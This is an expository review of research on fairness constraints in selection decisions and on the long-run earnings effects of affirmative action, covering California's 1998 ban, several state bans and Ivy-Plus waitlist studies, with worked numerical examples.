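Jabbari and Wang define the "price of fairness" as the share of its best possible gain that an institution loses, in the worst case, by obeying their limit on the gap in average scores. An invented example shows why this share can reach 100% in a single round.

Each group has 100 people, 98 of whom score 30. The other two score 90 and 10 in group A, while both score 50 in group B, so each group averages 30.4. A loan to the person who scores 90 would earn the lender a profit and raise her score by 5 points on average. A loan to anyone else would hurt both the borrower and the lender, so the lender refuses to make it. Lending to her would raise group A's average 0.05 points above group B's, and no loan in group B could close that gap. If the rule allows no gap between the averages, the lender has to turn away its only profitable customer. If it allows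 a gap of 0.01 points, the lender can offer her a loan with a probability of 20% and keep a fifth of the expected profit.

Over many rounds, the institution can follow what Jabbari and Wang call an investment policy. It selects everyone who can expect to gain, including people on whom it loses money at first. Their scores tend to rise to the maximum, where the institution earns the most from them, so the early losses become a shrinking share of the total. The gap between the groups' average scores also shrinks, because selected people from both groups end up at the same maximum, and any gap that remains is due to people the institution never selects.

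Jabbari and Wang simulated this with a million people whose chance of success rose linearly with their score. Over 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised each round's profit and two that limited the gap in every round.

Their proof that the price becomes small needs much stronger conditions, at least when scores change after every success or failure. Anyone who can expect to gain from selection must have a very low chance of failing, and each success must cut that chance by at least two-thirds. If scores run from 0 to 100 and group A starts with a 10-point advantage, the highest chance of failure allowed is 10% divided by a large constant, so perhaps 1%. At 1%, an applicant can be unprofitable only if a failure costs the institution at least 99 times what a success earns. College is much riskier, since about a third of white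 students and half of Black students in the US survey described earlier had no bachelor's degree at the follow-up.

Both results are consistent with the earlier warnings that fairness rules can cause harm, because the effect depends on which extra people the institution selects. For example, the invented college from the one-step model might belong to a university with a graduate school. The university loses 0.1 units on each middle scorer it admits, who has a 45% chance of success. If a successful middle scorer becomes a high scorer, whom the graduate school can admit for a gain of 0.6 units, the expected later gain is 0.27 units. This is more than the initial loss, so admitting middle scorers now benefits the university as well as the students.

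The university loses 0.8 units by admitting a low scorer, who has a 10% chance of success. A low scorer who succeeds becomes only a middle scorer, so another round of study cannot recover the loss. Admission also lowers the low scorer's own expected earnings. Demographic parity caused harm when it forced the college to admit 50 low scorers, and the equal opportunity bank in the 100-step lending simulation made a similar mistake. Jabbari and Wang rule this out in their many-round analysis by assuming that the institution never selects anyone whose selection would hurt both the institution and the applicant. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that some increase in fairness is worthwhile, but not that a larger increase is better.

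### When outcomes exist only for admitted students

A simulation's designer knows how every applicant would turn out, but a real college sees outcomes only for the students it admits, which is known as the selective labels problem. Valdrighi and colleagues show that ignoring the missing outcomes can completely hide a gap between groups. A college that checks equal opportunity only among admitted students will always find that it admitted 100% of the students who would succeed in both groups, because the check leaves out everyone it rejected. The measured gap is zero under any admissions rule, so a program trained on this measure has no gap to correct.

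The college could instead use a model to predict how rejected applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out the resulting bias for a simpler measure, the gap between groups in the share of all applicants who would succeed:

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + \big(r_B\,\varepsilon_B - r_A\,\varepsilon_A\big)$$

Here r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates the success of that group's rejected applicants.

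Suppose that 100 people apply from each group. The college admits 50 from group B, of whom 40 succeed. Another 20 of the 50 it rejected would have succeeded, and the model predicts this number correctly. The college admits only 20 from group A, of whom 16 succeed. Of the 80 it rejected, 36 would have succeeded, but the model predicts 44. It has overestimated their success rate by 10 percentage points. Since the college rejected 80% of the group, this creates a bias of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, exactly enough to hide the true gap:

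| | Truth (A, B) | Admitted students only (A, B) | With predictions (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who would succeed | 52%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 60%, 60% |
| Share of those successes admitted | 31%, 67% | 100%, 100% | 27%, 67% |

The same prediction error makes the equal opportunity gap look larger than it is, 40 points instead of 36. A model that is equally wrong about both groups can also distort the gap. If the model also overestimated group B's rejected applicants by 10 points, the bias for group B would be only 5 points, because the college rejected fewer of that group's applicants. The measured gap in the first row would then be 5 points instead of 8.

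Valdrighi and colleagues propose a training method that has the institution accept some applicants it is unsure about, then gives extra weight to the accepted people who most resemble the rejected ones. In a lending simulation, methods that relied on accepted borrowers alone left equal opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 points. The new method left a gap of 3 points, similar to the 5 points of a comparison method that had access to every true outcome. Fairness reduced the bank's profit. The bank started with 1,000 units and, according to the results table, had 1,246 under the new method, compared with about 1,625 under a method that only maximised profit.

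Better information made less difference in the Brazilian exam simulation. The gap in students' chances of passing averaged 15 points when the school ignored fairness and 12 points under the new method. It was also 12 points with access to every true outcome. Students' starting qualifications mattered more than who was admitted to the course.

The method requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of acceptance. In simulated lending, it still worked fairly well in a variant that gave some applicants no chance. But a college that has never admitted anyone below a certain score has no outcomes to learn from for applicants below that score, no matter how many entering classes it studies.

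### Training a rule on later outcomes

In the previous section's models and most simulations, someone must specify how a decision changes a person's future. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) introduced ELF, an algorithm that learns from records instead. Each record contains a person's characteristics and group, the earlier decision, the probability that the old rule would make that decision, and an outcome measured later, such as savings after two years.

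ELF estimates how a new rule would have performed by reweighting these records. Suppose the old rule admitted 20% of applicants of a certain kind and the new rule would admit 40%. Each admitted applicant of that kind then counts as two people, and each rejected one counts as 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. ELF uses one part of the records to choose a promising rule and the rest to test whether each group's average later outcome would meet a target, such as the average under the old rule. If the user sets the tolerance δ at 10%, ELF has at most a 10% chance of returning a rule that misses the target. When the evidence is too weak, it returns "No Solution Found".

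ELF's developers tested it on records of young people who had been in foster care in the US, using a model that predicted who would have a full-time job. In the main experiment's 500 trials, ELF never returned a rule that missed the target. Methods based on standard fairness constraints always missed it for Black youth and often for white youth. With 4,096 records, ELF found an acceptable rule 91% of the time. But the later outcomes were artificial, and a positive prediction always improved them, so the test did not cover the case that worried Liu and colleagues, in which a favourable decision harms the person who receives it.

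A college could in principle get the later outcomes from tax records, which cover rejected applicants as well as admitted ones. The admission probabilities are harder to find, because admissions officers do not record how likely they were to admit each applicant. If a group of applicants had no chance of admission under the old rule, ELF cannot evaluate a new rule that would admit them. If their chance was 1%, each one who got in could count as 100 people, and a few unusual careers could determine the result. ELF's guarantee also assumes that decisions still affect people in the same way as they did when the records began. Its developers acknowledge that this assumption may be unreasonable when the outcomes take a decade to arrive.

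ELF tests whether a rule meets a target but does not explain why one group gains more than another. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, divide the gap in two groups' total gains in qualifications into three parts. They do this by comparing the actual policy with two imaginary ones. Under one, the institution never selects anybody. Under the other, people move through life as they would under the actual policy, but researchers count each round's gain as if the institution had refused them in that round. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

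| Average total gain in qualifications | Group B | Group A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Same path, with each gain counted as if refused | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Nobody selected | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The direct effect of selection accounts for 6 − 3 = 3 points of the gap. The delayed effect accounts for 3 − 2 = 1 point, because earlier selections put people in a position to gain more later. The remaining 2 points would exist even if the institution selected nobody. A college could address the first two parts but would need help from schools or employers with the third.

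Lear and Zhang then trained simulated lenders to reduce the total gap, which changed the direct effect much more than the delayed one. They also added a requirement that people who would benefit equally from a loan have similar chances of getting one, whichever group they belong to. This reduced the direct effect further but again affected the delayed effect less. A college that copied this approach might therefore narrow the gap that opens during a degree but have little effect on the one that opens afterwards.

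Lear and Zhang's method needs either a realistic simulator or estimates of how qualifications change after admission and after rejection, for each group and each starting level. To estimate these changes, a college would have to test the same skills repeatedly in admitted and rejected applicants over many years. Earnings records cannot replace such tests, because pay can change even if skill does not.

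A lottery would provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose every year from 2027 a college picked 500 borderline applicants and admitted 250 at random. Each would have a known 50% chance of admission, which is what ELF and the selective labels method require for such applicants. By the earlier calculation, a study needs about 3,100 people in each group to detect a 5% effect on earnings, so the college would need 13 lotteries, the last in 2039. The applicants in that lottery would turn 33 in 2054, and the pooled result would be a reliable guide only if the value of admission had stayed roughly the same since 2027.

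## California's 1998 ban followed into applicants' thirties

California changed its admissions rules long enough ago that the effect on earnings can be seen. In July 1995 the Regents, who govern the University of California, voted to end race-based affirmative action. In November 1996 the state's voters passed Proposition 209, which prohibited public institutions from giving anyone preferential treatment on the basis of race, sex, colour, ethnicity or national origin. The ban took full effect with the class that entered in autumn 1998. Bleemer followed people who had applied just before or just after the ban until they were 34. He set out the estimates in full in a June 2021 draft and described the same pattern of results in words in the abstract of the final article, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in February 2022.

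### Two thresholds at Berkeley

The University of California began affirmative action in 1964, the first year in which Berkeley had more eligible applicants than places. By the 1990s the university required its campuses to admit at least half of their students on a formula score alone. This was the Academic Index:

$$AI = 1000 \times \min(\text{GPA},\,4) + \text{SAT I (two scores)} + \text{SAT II (three scores)}$$

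GPA is the applicant's average grade at school. Each test score has a maximum of 800, so the index has a maximum of 8,000. A document that Bleemer found in Berkeley's archives shows how the campus combined the index with group thresholds:

| Decision | Applicants who are not URM | URM applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed admission | Above 7,150 | Above 6,500 |
| Staff read the application | 7,000 to 7,150 | 6,000 to 6,500 |
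| Mostly rejected | Below 7,000 | Below 6,000 |

Under these thresholds, Berkeley would guarantee a place to a Hispanic applicant with a GPA of 3.6 and 600 on each of the five tests, an index of 6,600, and would almost certainly reject a white applicant with the same scores. The document seems to be an example, because its numbers match no particular year. Berkeley's actual guarantee for non-URM applicants started at 7,360 in 1996 and 7,430 in 1997.

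Apart from the middle band, this is the arrangement in the theoretical models, with a lower threshold for one group. But Berkeley was not trying to equalise selection rates. It admitted 49% of its URM applicants and 32% of the others in 1996–97, and 24% and 31% in 1998–99. It therefore violated demographic parity both before the ban, when URM applicants had the higher admission rate, and after it, when they had the lower one.

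Proposition 209 moved the university towards a single threshold, which is the unconstrained policy in Liu and colleagues' model. If the old rule had been causing relative harm, the ban should have raised URM applicants' later earnings.

### How the study compares applicants

Bleemer's database covers all California residents who applied for freshman admission to the university's eight undergraduate campuses between 1994 and 2002. He linked the applicants by name and birth date to the National Student Clearinghouse, which records enrolments and degrees at nearly all US colleges, and by social security number to the state wage file. The linked data include rejected applicants, so the study largely avoids the selective labels problem.

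The main comparison uses the 199,321 people who applied in 1996–99, of whom about 38,800 were URM. It estimates this equation for each outcome:

$$Y_i = \alpha_h + \delta_y + \beta_0\,\text{URM}_i + \beta\,(\text{URM}_i \times \text{After}_y) + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Y is the outcome for applicant i, such as wages. α accounts for differences between high schools, and δ for differences between application years. β₀ is the gap between URM and other applicants before the ban, X contains the grades and test scores that make up the Academic Index, and ε is everything else. The main estimate, β, is the change in the gap after the ban among applicants from the same schools with similar academic records.

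Berkeley's admission rates provide a simple check on the method. The rate fell by 24.8 percentage points for URM applicants and 1.5 points for everyone else, a difference of 23.3 points. Bleemer estimates a difference of 24.5 points after adjusting for schools, grades and scores.

### Enrolment first, wages last

The effects of the ban appeared over 18 years:

| Outcome | When known for the 1998 class | Estimated change for URM applicants |
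|---|---|---|
| Admission to Berkeley, if they applied | 1998 | −24.5 points |
| Enrolment at the three most selective campuses | 1998 | −7.6 points |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, bottom academic quartile | 2004 | −4.3 points |
| Average annual wages, ages 24 to 34 | 2004–2014 | About −5% |
| Graduate degree within 18 years | 2016 | −1.3 points |

Enrolment at Berkeley, UCLA and San Diego fell most among applicants in the middle of the URM academic range, by 13 percentage points in the second quartile of the index and 17 in the third. Many of these students went to less selective campuses of the university, where they displaced lower-scoring URM applicants, some of whom went to the California State University system or community colleges. On average, URM applicants ended up at four-year colleges with SAT scores 20 points lower and six-year graduation rates 1.7 percentage points lower.

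The effect on degrees is much less uniform. Among all URM applicants, the share with a bachelor's degree after six years fell by 0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 4.3-point fall in the bottom quartile is clearer, although its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 7.1 points. The share of all URM applicants with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) fell by 1 point.

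Wages fell by an average of $1,800 a year between ages 24 and 34, and by $2,400 in the early thirties. The gap had not closed by 34, but the proportional loss did not grow with age in the way life-cycle bias might suggest. It was about 5% over the whole period and 4% in the early thirties.

Bleemer attributes the fall to Hispanic applicants, whose average wages dropped by $2,300 a year. For Black applicants he estimates a drop of only $480, with a confidence interval from a loss of about $2,200 to a gain of $1,200. The estimates are closer in proportional terms, with a drop of 5% for Hispanic applicants and 3% for Black applicants. The estimate for Black applicants is imprecise because they made up only about a fifth of the URM group. Its interval, from roughly −7% to +1%, includes both no effect and the 5% drop estimated for Hispanic applicants.

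A smaller change in where Black applicants studied cannot explain their smaller earnings loss. Their enrolment at the three most selective campuses fell by 10.6 points, compared with 6.3 points for Hispanic applicants. A few more Black applicants went to Ivy-Plus colleges, whose graduates often leave California and so drop out of its wage records. Bleemer calculates that this could account for only a small part of the difference between the two groups in the number of years they earned over $100,000.

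### Other explanations for the fall in wages

Difference-in-differences assumes that without the ban, the gap between URM and other applicants would have stayed the same. This assumption doesn't hold for wages, since URM applicants' wages were already falling relative to other applicants' in the classes before 1998, probably because inequality was rising in California.

Bleemer's correction replaces each applicant's wage with a rank among college-educated Californians of the same ethnic group born in 1974–78, most of whom had started college before the ban. If pay falls for Hispanic graduates, a Hispanic applicant whose pay falls equally keeps the same rank. The downward trend disappears on this measure, but URM applicants who applied just after the ban still rank about one percentile lower than those who applied just before. One percentile is worth about $1,940 a year, close to the original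 estimate of $1,800. The result holds even if the groups' ranks were diverging by almost 0.15 percentiles a year, but the log-wage estimate is sensitive to such a trend.

The wage loss is $1,822 when measured against people who applied in 1996–97, and $2,555 when measured against those who applied in 1994–95. If a steady trend accounted for the whole difference, it would be worth roughly $370 a year, and correcting for it would reduce the loss from the ban to about $1,100. But some campuses had begun to reduce preferences in 1996, which would also make the loss look larger against the earlier baseline. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

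The state file has wages for about 69% of applicants in a given year, and for 89% in at least one year between ages 24 and 34. When Bleemer compared 1998–99 applicants with those from 1996–97, the ban did not change the number of years in which URM applicants had recorded wages. Compared with 1994–95, the number fell by 0.22 years out of 11. Even if the number had stayed the same, the mix of applicants with missing wages could have changed.

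When URM students lost places at selective campuses, other applicants took them, so the comparison group gained. There were about four other applicants for every URM applicant, so a 1-point fall in the URM enrolment rate would mean a rise of about 0.25 points for the others. The measured difference would be 1.25 points, a fifth of it due to the others' gains. If a place was worth the same to everyone, the true loss to URM applicants would be about 4% instead of the measured 5%.

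Bleemer estimates that the ban deterred about 250 Black and 900 Hispanic students a year from applying, or 12–13% of the usual number of applicants. He reached this estimate by comparing the number of applicants from each high school with the number of its graduates who had completed the required courses. Nearly 80% of the deterred students would probably have been admitted to at least one campus.

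An earlier study by Kate Antonovics and Ben Backes had found much less deterrence. *Research and Analyses on the Impact of Proposition 209 in California* (University of California Office of the President, 2020) reports that they used sending SAT scores to a campus as a stand-in for applying there, and found only a small relative decline among minority students. Bleemer matched the test records to actual applications and found that fewer than 60% of students who sent their scores to Berkeley or UCLA applied. Students could send scores months before the application deadline, so the records did not show who later changed their minds.

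If the deterred students would have earned more than average, their absence would lower the average even if the ban harmed nobody. For their absence alone to produce a 5% fall, the missing 12% would have needed to earn about 44% more than the URM students with similar schools, grades and scores who still applied. That seems unlikely, though a smaller difference could explain part of the fall. Bleemer also added family income, parents' occupations and other details to the equation, and the wage estimate hardly changed. The estimate excludes any losses to the deterred students themselves.

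A loss of $1,800 averaged over all URM applicants implies a larger loss for those whose college changed. Bleemer estimates that the ban kept at least about 1,200 URM applicants a year, or 12%, from attending a campus they would otherwise have attended. If the whole loss fell on them, they would each have lost about $15,000, a quarter of the average wage. If a third of applicants changed college, each would have lost about $5,500.

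Bleemer also estimated how much each college typically adds to its students' wages. Those estimates imply that the change in where URM applicants enrolled should have cost them $400 to $900 a year in their early thirties, well below the measured loss of $2,400. He concludes that selective campuses benefited these students more than the average student. Alternatively, the $2,400 estimate may still include some effect of trends or of changes in who applied.

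### The mismatch hypothesis

The mismatch hypothesis predicts the opposite result. The economist Thomas Sowell proposed a version of it in 1972, and the UCLA law professor Richard Sander and the journalist Stuart Taylor developed it in their 2012 book *Mismatch*. They argue that a student who is much less prepared than her classmates may struggle in courses taught at the pace that suits them, get low grades, give up a science major or leave without a degree, but might do well at a less selective college. In the Daily Bruin's *Lawsuit against the UC is about advocating for data transparency* (2018), Sander stressed that most students admitted with large preferences are talented, and that the question is which college would best help them succeed.

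Some California data appear to support this. Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues (2014) found in *Affirmative Action and University Fit* that minority graduation rates at the University of California rose by 4.35 points after the ban. They also found that some campuses were better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones, a difference that mattered most for students with the weakest qualifications. But in the paper's 2012 version, better matching of students to campuses accounted for only 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, in the preferred specification.

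Bleemer measured a different group from Arcidiacono and colleagues. A university's graduation rate covers only students who enrol there, so it can rise simply because less-prepared students go elsewhere. Suppose that before a ban, a university enrols 30 well-prepared minority students with an 80% chance of graduating and 20 less-prepared minority students with a 60% chance. After the ban, the less-prepared students attend other colleges, where their chance is 50%.

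| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates among the 30 well-prepared students | 24 | 24 |
| Graduates among the 20 less-prepared students | 12 | 10 |
| The university's own minority graduation rate | 72% | 80% |
| Graduates among all 50 students | 36 | 34 |

The university's rate rises by 8 points even though two fewer students graduate. Researchers can allow for this by comparing students with the same preparation, but only if they measure preparation precisely enough. Bleemer argues that the data used by Arcidiacono and colleagues recorded test scores and school grades too coarsely. When he used exact scores and grades instead, the apparent rise in graduation rates disappeared.

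His results are hard to reconcile with mismatch as an account of the average student. The hypothesis should apply most strongly to the least-prepared URM applicants, but they are the ones whose degree completion fell. The estimated 1.2-point rise in the third quartile could easily be due to chance.

He also tested the claim about science, using transcripts from five campuses. Before the ban, URM students were 11 percentage points less likely than others to continue from one introductory STEM course to the next. Among students with similar schools, grades and scores, the gap was 2 points. After the ban, URM students' SAT scores ranked about 4 percentiles higher within their classes, but their course grades did not improve. Their chance of continuing rose by an estimated 0.6 points, with a confidence interval from −2.3 to 3.5. This is good evidence that a small improvement in class rank did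 not help much, but weaker evidence about the effect of moving to a college where the student would be near the top of the class.

The dispute became public in 2020, before Californians voted that November to reject Proposition 16, which would have repealed the ban. The College Fix's *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities but won't release data* reported Sander's objection that minority enrolment had recovered by 1999 and was well above its 1997 level in 2000. *Fact Check and Research Synthesis* (2020), from UCLA's Civil Rights Project, challenged his account. Sander's totals do not contradict Bleemer's findings, because enrolment can grow with the number of applicants even if each one's chances are lower. The average number of URM applicants a year rose from about 9,500 in 1996–97 to 9,900 in 1998–99, while the share who enrolled at the university fell from 44% to 40%.

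Sander's work with Antonovics suggests the ban may have benefited URM students who still got in. According to the University of California Office of the President's summary, they found that minority applicants admitted after the ban were, if anything, slightly more likely to accept their places. They suggest that a University of California degree had become a stronger signal of ability. This fits Kannan and colleagues' model, in which a stricter cut-off for a group raises employers' estimates of its graduates. Bleemer's average already includes any such benefit and still shows a loss.

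### Who gained the places

Whether the ban did more harm than good depends partly on how much the white and Asian applicants who received the places benefited from them. Bleemer estimated this from Berkeley's admission guarantee in 1996 and 1997. Non-URM applicants just above the guarantee's threshold were almost certain to be admitted, while those just below it had about a 50% chance. A few test points could separate the two groups, so they should otherwise be alike. Berkeley set the threshold after seeing that year's scores, so applicants could not aim for it.

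Applicants just above the threshold were no more likely to earn a graduate degree than those just below it, and their wages in their early thirties were similar. Only about a third of the extra people admitted chose to enrol. Most would otherwise have gone to UCLA, San Diego or a college in another state, which were about as good for wages as Berkeley by Bleemer's measure.

But the comparison could not have detected a moderate benefit. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of enrolling at Berkeley by about 17 percentage points (a third of 50). If enrolling raised wages by 10%, average wages would be 1.7% higher above the threshold. By the earlier power calculation, detecting that difference would take about 26,600 people on each side, and Bleemer had a total of 6,086 within 400 points of the threshold.

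A similar comparison at Davis also found no gain in wages, even though applicants just below its threshold went to colleges with lower estimated effects on wages. That evidence is weaker because applications to Davis jumped 13% at the threshold, which suggests that some people knew where it was.

Bleemer's brief for the University of California Office of the President reports no measurable change in white or Asian applicants' average long-run outcomes. He infers that the old policy made better use of the places, because URM students gained more from them than other students would have. The evidence tends to support this inference, but he used different methods to estimate the two groups' gains. Berkeley's treatment of URM applicants produced no sharp jump in their admission rate, so he could not run the same test for them as for other applicants.

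The wage results suggest that the thresholds used before the ban did not cause relative harm to URM applicants as a whole. The group did better at the old selection rates than at the new ones, but the peak of the outcome curve could lie on either side of the old rates, so the results do not show whether the old thresholds were the best ones for the group.

### Waiting for earnings, then for data

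The class that entered in 1998 turned 34 in 2014, so researchers could not have measured its wages at that age before then. The university first published Bleemer's wage statistics in 2019, as institutional research. His working paper followed in 2020 and the journal article in 2022. The delay after 2014 came from obtaining, linking and analysing existing records.

A researcher with the linked records could probably have detected much of this result by about 2010, when the first classes admitted under the ban were approaching 30. The proportional loss was at least as large in applicants' twenties as in their early thirties, and the sample was several times larger than the earlier power calculation requires to detect a 5% effect.

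Few researchers could get such records. Arcidiacono and colleagues used data that the university had released after a request from Sander and the economist Joseph Hotz. Sander wrote in the Daily Bruin in 2018 that this release was ten years old and that many economists had relied on it. By then he was suing the university over access to data. Bleemer worked for the university as a researcher while he did his study. The College Fix reported complaints that the university would not release the data behind his findings, which critics needed to rerun his wage equation. When the journal published the results, most of the 1998 entrants were 41 or 42.

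## Other admissions studies with earnings, and why they differ

Bleemer found that URM applicants' average wages fell by about 5% after California's ban. Other researchers have reported larger losses, no loss, or an effect only among the very highest earners. Much of this variation comes from whom they compared, how long they waited to measure earnings, and which measure they used.

### Four state bans in census data

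In *The long-run impacts of banning affirmative action in US higher education*, Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim (2024) examined the first four state bans, in Texas (1997), California (1998), Washington (1999) and Florida (2001). They used data on US-born adults aged 25 to 51 from the 2000 census and the annual census surveys from 2001 to 2021. They grouped people by state of birth, so their data include people who later moved away, who are missing from Bleemer's wage file.

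They compared people who turned 17 in the ten years before a ban with people who turned 17 after it. Their main estimates set each group's change against the change for people of the same sex and ethnicity in states without a ban:

| Change after a ban | College degree (points) | Earnings of those in work | Employment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic women | −4.0* | −8.1%* | −3.6* |
| Black women | +0.3 | −4.2% | −0.4 |
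| White women | +0.6 | +3.3%* | +0.4 |
| Hispanic men | +0.6 | −0.7% | +0.9 |
| Black men | +0.2 | +2.6% | +2.0 |
| White men | +0.3 | +0.4% | +0.4 |

Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one significant estimate in a table of 18. This table has four significant estimates, and three of them are for Hispanic women.

The evidence of gains for Black men is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their earnings runs from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 7.9%. When Antman and colleagues compared Black men with white men in the same state, employment rose in all four states, by an average of 2.1 points. They suggest that Black men may have received larger admissions preferences than women, and so have been more affected by mismatch, but they had no admissions records to test this with.

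Results also differed between states. Relative to white women, Hispanic women's earnings fell by about 13% in California and 9% in Florida, but rose by a statistically insignificant 2% in Texas. This may be partly because Texas had replaced affirmative action with a plan that guaranteed university places to top students from every high school.

### The problem of studying everyone

Bleemer studied applicants to one university system. Antman and colleagues studied whole birth cohorts, in which most people never applied to a selective college. This dilutes any effect of admissions. Suppose a ban causes 5% of a group to lose their places at a leading public university, and each of them earns 25% less as a result, the top of the range Antman and colleagues cite from earlier research. The group's average earnings would then fall by only 1.25%.

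A study of this size could easily miss such a change. The estimate for Hispanic men has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the true effect would have to be about 10% for the study to detect it reliably. The lack of a clear change among men therefore does not show that men who lost places were unharmed.

Dilution also makes the estimate for Hispanic women hard to explain. For the group's average earnings to fall by 8.1%, about a third of all Hispanic women in these cohorts would have had to lose a college place and earn 25% less as a result. The four-point fall in the share with degrees is also too small to explain the estimate. Even if a degree raised earnings by 60%, that fall would reduce the average by only 2.4%.

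Antman and colleagues agree that displaced students are unlikely to explain the whole loss. They suggest the bans may have lowered expectations of going to college among a wider group of people, or affected whether those people looked for work. They consider a general change in the labour market less likely, because it would have had to affect only the later cohorts.

But a change in hiring rules, such as the one that came with California's ban, could have done that. Women who turned 17 ten years before the ban were 27 when it took effect, and many would already have had jobs. Bleemer's narrower range of application years largely avoids this problem.

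The estimate also depends on what happened in other states. The 4-point fall in Hispanic women's degree completion is larger than the average fall of 1.7 points relative to white women in the same states, because Hispanic women elsewhere were becoming more likely to finish college. If they were doing so for reasons that did not apply in the four states with bans, the comparison overstates their effect. The result for Hispanic women is in the same direction as Bleemer's, but 8.1% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of admissions alone.

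### Admitted or rejected from a waitlist

Chetty and colleagues avoided dilution by studying individual applicants to Ivy-Plus colleges. These colleges have no published score cut-off, so the researchers used waitlists instead of comparing applicants just above and just below one. According to the researchers' 2023 working paper, the colleges put about 10% of applicants on a waitlist and later admitted 3.3% of those.

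Comparing the waitlisted applicants who got in with those who did not is informative only if the choice between them was close to chance. The choice might be close to chance if a college picks someone because its orchestra needs an oboist. But an admissions officer might also notice promise that does not appear in the data, in which case the admitted applicants would have earned more even if they had been turned down.

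To check, Chetty and colleagues looked at whether other Ivy-Plus colleges admitted the same applicants. Applicants whom one college admitted in the normal way had about a 50% chance of admission at another, compared with less than 10% for those it rejected outright. But applicants admitted from a waitlist were no more likely than others on the waitlist to receive an offer from another Ivy-Plus college. They should have been more likely to receive one if colleges had also picked the most promising people from their waitlists.

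The test used only decisions by lower-ranked colleges. A college that wants to fill its places may pass over a waitlisted applicant who already has an offer from a more prestigious one. This would make the colleges' decisions look unrelated, or even opposed, for reasons other than merit.

The test also assumes that the colleges value similar hidden qualities. If one looked for mathematical talent and another for artistic talent, their decisions could be unrelated even though both were choosing people with better prospects. Chetty and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found that the colleges tended to reward the same qualities among those recorded in the data.

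Colleges favoured the children of alumni and of parents in the top 1% of incomes when admitting applicants from the waitlist, so admission was not fully random. But leaving out these applicants and recruited athletes barely changed the results, and the applicants who got in had slightly lower test scores than those who did not. There is good evidence that the two groups had similar prospects.

In the journal version of their paper, Chetty and colleagues estimate that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of the average flagship public university raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. The working paper's estimate was 60%. They also estimate that attending an Ivy-Plus college almost triples the chance of working at a prestigious firm, which they define as one that employs unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates given what it pays.

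### Earnings at 33 for people who are not yet 33

Most of the applicants were too young for the data to include their earnings at 33. The tax records ended in 2021, so they covered earnings at that age only for people born in 1988 or earlier. Most of those people had applied to college by about 2006, while the admissions records ran to 2015.

For the few classes old enough to be observed at 33, the working paper directly compares applicants admitted from a waitlist with rejected ones. Those admitted were about 5 percentage points more likely to be in the top 1% at that age, but the estimate was imprecise. There had been almost no difference at 25, so a study that stopped measuring then would have missed the later difference.

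For the larger sample, Chetty and colleagues predicted each person's chance of reaching the top 1% from their employer or graduate school at age 25. They used the share of people born in 1974–88 who had been at the same place at that age and later reached the top 1%. If 8% of a consulting firm's earlier recruits had done so, they gave a new recruit an 8% chance.

By this measure, admission from a waitlist raised the chance of reaching the top 1% by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6. This estimate is much more precise than the direct one, but it assumes that graduates of different colleges have the same prospects once they join the same firm. If Ivy-Plus graduates are promoted faster than colleagues from other colleges, the method understates the effect of admission. It also assumes that working at a given firm leads to the same career now as it did for earlier recruits.

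Many rejected applicants went to another excellent college, so the 2.5-point gain understates the difference between an Ivy-Plus college and a leading public university. After adjusting for this, the gain on the predicted measure was 4.7 points, from about 10% to 15%.

The working paper's headline figure combines the waitlist estimate with a comparison of students who had similar test scores and backgrounds. Those who had attended Ivy-Plus colleges were 8.4 points more likely to be in the top 1% at 33 than those who had attended leading public universities. On the predicted measure, this gap was about 5.4 points, and the waitlist estimate was 4.7 points, or 87% of the gap. Applying the same percentage to the 8.4-point gap gives the headline effect of roughly 7 points at 33.

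The headline effect is therefore partly a forecast. The direct comparison at 33 supports its direction but is too imprecise to confirm its size.

### Average earnings and top earnings

Attending an Ivy-Plus college had little effect on average earnings. This agrees with an influential study by Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger (2002), who compared students who had been admitted to similar sets of colleges but had chosen different ones. Suppose two students are admitted to both Yale and Penn State, and one attends each. Both admissions offices judged both students good enough, so the two are more alike than a typical Yale student and a typical Penn State student. Among people who had entered college in 1976, Dale and Krueger found that those who had chosen more selective colleges earned about the same in 1995, on average, as those with similar offers who had chosen less selective ones.

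One weakness of the design is that a student who turns down Yale may have unusual reasons, such as a scholarship elsewhere or confidence that she will succeed anywhere. If students who expect to do well are more willing to choose the cheaper college, the comparison understates the value of the selective one.

Chetty and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with their own data. They again found little effect on average earnings, but Ivy-Plus students were about 4 percentage points more likely to be predicted to reach the top 1%, close to the waitlist result. The two studies do not conflict, because Dale and Krueger estimated effects only on average earnings.

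A college can produce many more top earners without raising the average, partly because "average earnings" in these studies usually means an average of ranks or logarithms, both of which shrink differences at the top. In an invented example, a college admits 100 applicants and rejects 100 similar ones. Of the rejected applicants, 90 earn $90,000 and 10 earn $200,000. Admission changes the earnings of only five people, who earn $600,000 instead of $200,000. The example assumes that $200,000 is at the 98th percentile for their age and $600,000 is at the 99.8th.

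| Measure | Effect of admission |
|---|---|
| Share earning over $261,000 (the top 1% at 33) | From 0% to 5% |
| Average in dollars | +20% |
| Average of log earnings | About +5.6% |
| Average percentile rank | +0.09 percentiles |
| Median | No change |

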